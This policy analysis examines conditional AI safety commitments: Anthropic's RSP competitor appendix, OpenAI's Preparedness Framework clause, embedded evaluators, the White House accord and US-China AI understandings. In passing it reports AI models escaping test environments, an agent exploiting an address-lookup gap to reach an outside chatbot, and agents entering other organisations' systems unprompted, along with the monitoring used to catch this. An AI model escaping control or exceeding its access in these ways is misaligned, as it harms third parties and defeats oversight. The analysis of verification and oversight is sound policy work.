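*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research centre GovAI, describes a second reason. Reaching a danger threshold used to oblige Anthropic to adopt very costly safeguards or even stop, so the company had an incentive not to declare that it had reached one. This incentive was already relevant two weeks before the rewrite, when Anthropic determined that its newest model had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that such judgments were becoming harder and more subjective than it would like.

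Critics objected that Anthropic had given up its defining promise. GovAI also worries that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. This would run counter to the policy's aim of preventing a race to the bottom, and Anthropic cannot rule it out because it argues that companies respond to one another.

### What releases Anthropic, and what binds it

The appendix covers three situations.

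| Situation | Evidence Anthropic requires | What it then promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is ahead | "Clear evidence" that no rival will soon have a highly capable model | To delay development and release until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk |
| Its rivals are careful | "Strong evidence" that every rival at or near that level can make such an argument | To delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs |
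| One rival has a better safeguard | Strong evidence of a significant improvement that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | A significant effort to match it, but not necessarily a delay |

A "highly capable" model is one that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic would also apply the term if AI progress doubled in speed and automated research was a plausible cause. In July it narrowed this second test, so that the threshold would not count as crossed if AI tools greatly accelerated research but the overall pace of progress stayed the same because other sources had weakened. The two promises to delay therefore depend first on Anthropic's judgment of its own models.

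Anthropic's conditions also reverse the burden of proof in Lavrov's pledge, which holds until Russia finds a violation. Anthropic is free to go ahead until it finds that its rivals are safe or far behind. Suppose it sees a 40% chance that one of them has weak protections. Under the model clause's 75% threshold, a promisor would remain bound by its pledge. Anthropic would be free to go ahead, because a 60% chance that all its rivals are careful is hardly "strong evidence".

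The word "every" makes the second promise even harder to trigger. If Anthropic has five rivals, all of them careful, and an independent 80% chance of obtaining strong evidence that each one is, it will have that evidence for all five only 33% of the time. The rest of the time the promise does not apply, even though every company has done what Anthropic hoped for. A single careless developer also stops the promise from applying, however little it contributes to the danger.

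The first promise is easier to end than to trigger, because it binds Anthropic only once the company has clear evidence of its lead but ends as soon as "we no longer believe we have a significant lead". Unlike Lavrov's statement, this wording is expressly self-judging.

It is also hard to tell whether a rival is ahead. Companies have commercial reasons to announce progress early, and an exaggerated announcement could release Anthropic from a delay that was still justified. If a company kept its best model secret, Anthropic might continue a delay based on a lead it had already lost.

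There is a wide gap between the first two situations. Neither promise to delay applies if one rival is close behind and has poor protections, which is when a race would be most dangerous. Anthropic calls the commitments limited, expects that it will often lack the information to apply them, and says it would strongly consider a pause in cases they do not cover. In April it clarified that it can still pause whenever it sees fit, but rivals can't rely on this because it isn't a promise to pause.

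The best feature of the appendix is that it gives a careful rival a reason to publish evidence of its own safety. If that company can prove it is safe, and the others can too, Anthropic must match their safety or wait. Most compliance conditions give a counterpart no such reason.

### Who checks Anthropic's judgment

Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, approve them. If a decision to go ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' systems create much of the danger anyway, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve the report. That report must compare Anthropic's abilities and protections with those of its rivals and explain how the comparison affected the decision.

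This amounts to a duty to give reasons, and few governments have accepted one this specific. But Anthropic does not have to warn a rival before finding that rival's safeguards inadequate, or hear the rival's response. The reasons may also come out months after the decision.

Outside reviewers may get to examine those reasons. Anthropic must bring them in if a report covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out too much for readers to judge its conclusions. Since April the Trust can also request a review at other times, and it must approve the reviewers. They may publish their disagreements. They would do roughly the job of the neutral panel suggested earlier, but they would see only what Anthropic knows about its rivals and could not inspect a rival's offices.

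The company can also change the condition itself. It revised the policy four times between February and July 2026, and it only has to publish each new version by the day that version takes effect. Most of the changes were small, and some strengthened the oversight. Still, a treaty partner would hesitate to rely on a clause that the other side could rewrite without advance notice.

The new version still gives Anthropic an incentive to put off declaring a model highly capable, which was GovAI's second reason for the rewrite. After such a declaration, Anthropic may have to delay the model and submit to outside review. The incentive is weaker than before because a pause no longer follows automatically, but the same people still decide whether a model is highly capable.

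### OpenAI's floor

In April 2025, OpenAI added a shorter clause to its Preparedness Framework, the equivalent policy. The company wrote that it "may adjust" its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported that critics of the update singled out this clause.

The clause has four conditions. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that the risks have changed and publicly acknowledge the adjustment. It must also judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, which OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must still keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably meaning more protective than those of the company it is responding to.

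If two companies adopted the same clause, the last condition would limit a mutual decline in safeguards to one step. Suppose the first company lowers its safeguards because the second released a system with weaker ones. The first must still keep its safeguards stronger than the second's, so the second cannot cite the first as a reason to lower its own. The weakness is that OpenAI ranks the safeguards itself, and each company may honestly think its own are better.

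The clause's trigger is easier to observe than Anthropic's, since everyone can see a release, but it misses incidents involving unreleased models. In July 2026 an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, the model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI never planned to release. A rival with the same clause would have had no release to cite as grounds for responding.

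OpenAI promises to acknowledge an adjustment but not to give advance notice of it, so a statement on the day of the change would satisfy the promise. It also does not promise to publish its evidence. Promising both would be a small burden, and a rival that OpenAI had misjudged could then correct the mistake before OpenAI acted on it.

OpenAI's competitor clause may not last. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework that contains it. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still used the 2025 version to classify a new model. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* mentioned that another framework was in preparation, covering documents that would have to justify each large training run. OpenAI does not appear to have published a replacement for the clause.

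Google DeepMind, the third large developer with such a policy, was vaguer in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. Its adoption of the framework's protocols could depend on whether other relevant organisations adopted similar ones. Outsiders cannot tell from this wording whether the company would be free of its commitment if a single organisation failed to adopt similar protocols, or only if most of the industry failed to.

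### Pledges to slow down

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling on companies to pace the development of the most advanced AI. He proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company, coordination among companies on the speed of progress, and cooperation among governments. Anthropic committed to the first step unilaterally. The other two need partners, so they are only proposals for now.

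Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed the same day that the industry should pace itself and promised to match Anthropic's pledge on evaluators. This is the easiest kind of conditional pledge to judge, because Anthropic had already made the announcement that triggered it. The pledge only required OpenAI to admit evaluators, and neither company's pledge on evaluators requires it to slow its training.

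The difficulty was deciding what counted as a match. Both companies had spoken of access like an employee's. On 16 November OpenAI announced a pilot with four organisations that study AI safety: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the assessors can see models still in training, source code, training data and monitoring systems, as far as each evaluation requires. Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months to look for signs that models could secretly work against their developers.

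The outside assessors have less access than an employee. Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* reports an objection from Sydney Von Arx, who founded a safety research group called Nightingale, that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to staff and none could read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This rule discourages whistleblowers who might reveal what monitoring misses. OpenAI replied that no standards for this work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to others, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

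The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of assessors but concluded that the pilot does not meet Altman's commitment. This is clearly right about access, though it is less clear whether OpenAI has broken its word, because Altman set no deadline and the company calls the pilot a first phase. The pledge has still been easier to test than any other in this field. Outsiders needed only days to identify the shortfall, because they had a standard to compare the pilot with and OpenAI and Apollo had published its terms.

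The assessors could also supply some of the evidence that Anthropic's appendix requires. Apollo will publish two reports on OpenAI's training, testing and internal use of its models. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential material, including evidence, but may not request a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how a removal affects its conclusions. A rival that read these reports would no longer have to rely on OpenAI's own claims about its safety. To have "strong evidence" about all leading developers, the rival would need something similar from each of the others, in China as well as the United States.

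OpenAI has also paused some of its own work without requiring other developers to do the same. In August it announced that it had halted part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. On 20 September an agent in training found a gap in the system that looks up internet addresses and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that monitoring detected this within 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the work about two and a half hours later. It then suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

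These pauses weaken the claim that no company can stop alone without falling behind, but only for short pauses with a definite purpose. Stopping for eleven days probably did little to weaken OpenAI's position. Anthropic's argument concerns a pause of unknown length, during which a less careful company could overtake it.

Rivals had no independent way to confirm that OpenAI had stopped. OpenAI now manages its research computing from a central system, the Control Room, that can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds. If outside assessors could read that system's records, they could certify a pause while it was under way. Their certification would be more useful to a competitor deciding whether to pause too than any statement from OpenAI's chief executive.

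### The White House accord

OpenAI linked its pilot to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026. "Super Intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. The accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. It is voluntary and has no legal force, so a signatory can stop complying even if no rival has violated it.

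In its November announcement, OpenAI said that the assessments support its commitments under the accord, which it described as an agreement to independent assessments of its safety controls. As thezvi notes, the announcement did not mention Altman's pledge. The pilot appears to comply with the accord but falls short of that pledge. A promisor with two overlapping promises can choose to be judged by the easier one, so a drafter should state whether a new promise replaces an older one or adds to it.

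Outsiders could recognise some violations of the accord, such as a company's failure to hire an auditor or set up a committee. But the auditor judges whether the controls work, and the auditor's independence depends on terms that each company negotiates. A court can demand more evidence. California sued OpenAI in November, and the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". OpenAI may win, but the lawsuit could force it to disclose documents that it would not disclose under any voluntary accord.

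### Washington and Beijing

The United States and China reached two understandings on AI in the autumn of 2026. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports the first from a White House fact sheet on Trump's September summit with Xi Jinping. The two governments would hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next meeting by November, and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. China's statement called it an AI dialogue and avoided Trump's term, "super intelligence". Berkowitz notes that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other.

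The second pledge came out of the November meeting in Shenzhen. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). This is broader than Xi's 2024 agreement with President Joe Biden that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. It is also less definite, because a "major" operation is much harder to define than a nuclear weapon.

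In these American accounts, neither understanding contains a compliance condition, such as a US offer to hold something back for as long as China does the same. Bessent also kept the Shenzhen understanding separate from the contest over technology, in which the United States had tightened its restrictions on China's access to AI chips only days earlier. This separation protects the understanding from trade disputes, but it also means neither side has offered anything it could withdraw if the other violated the understanding.

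| Commitment | What would break it | Who could tell |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | No meeting by November | Anyone, if the two sides announce their meetings |
| Incident channel | An unanswered message | The side that sent it |
| Incident channel | A serious incident that one side conceals | Perhaps nobody outside that country |
| Human involvement | A major operation that an AI system starts by itself | Hardly anyone outside that military |
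| White House accord | No auditor or board committee | Anyone |
| White House accord | Controls that exist only on paper | The auditor, or a court |

The rule on human involvement is the hardest to test. Suppose an AI system selects 500 targets and an officer approves the whole list in one minute. The operation complies with Bessent's wording because a human was involved, although the officer can hardly have examined the targets. The strikes would have looked the same from outside if the officer had not been there. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

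Vague terms can do harm later. Reagan's officials could not agree on what "equal restraint" required of Moscow. An American or Chinese leader who wanted to abandon a future AI agreement could accuse the other side of breaking the Shenzhen understanding, and the accusation would be hard to disprove. Leaders may also cite vague statements as proof that they have dealt with the problem.

The case for the channel is stronger than the case for the rule on human involvement, because a channel can be useful even if nobody can verify anything. According to ITPro, OpenAI's agents have already entered other organisations' systems, including an Australian government website, without being instructed to. If an American company's agents did the same to a Chinese ministry, Beijing might well take it for an attack by the American government. A quick message could prevent that false alarm if Beijing had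 some reason to believe it. Using the channel would also give officials practice in asking questions before making accusations.

The two governments could make the channel testable without inspections by agreeing on what must be reported and how quickly. Each might promise to notify the other within 24 hours of learning that an AI system developed on its territory had entered a computer network in the other country without permission, and to answer questions about it within three days. The country whose network had been entered would often find evidence of the intrusion itself. If no notice came, it would have grounds to ask why, and a failure to answer within three days would be a violation it could date and describe.
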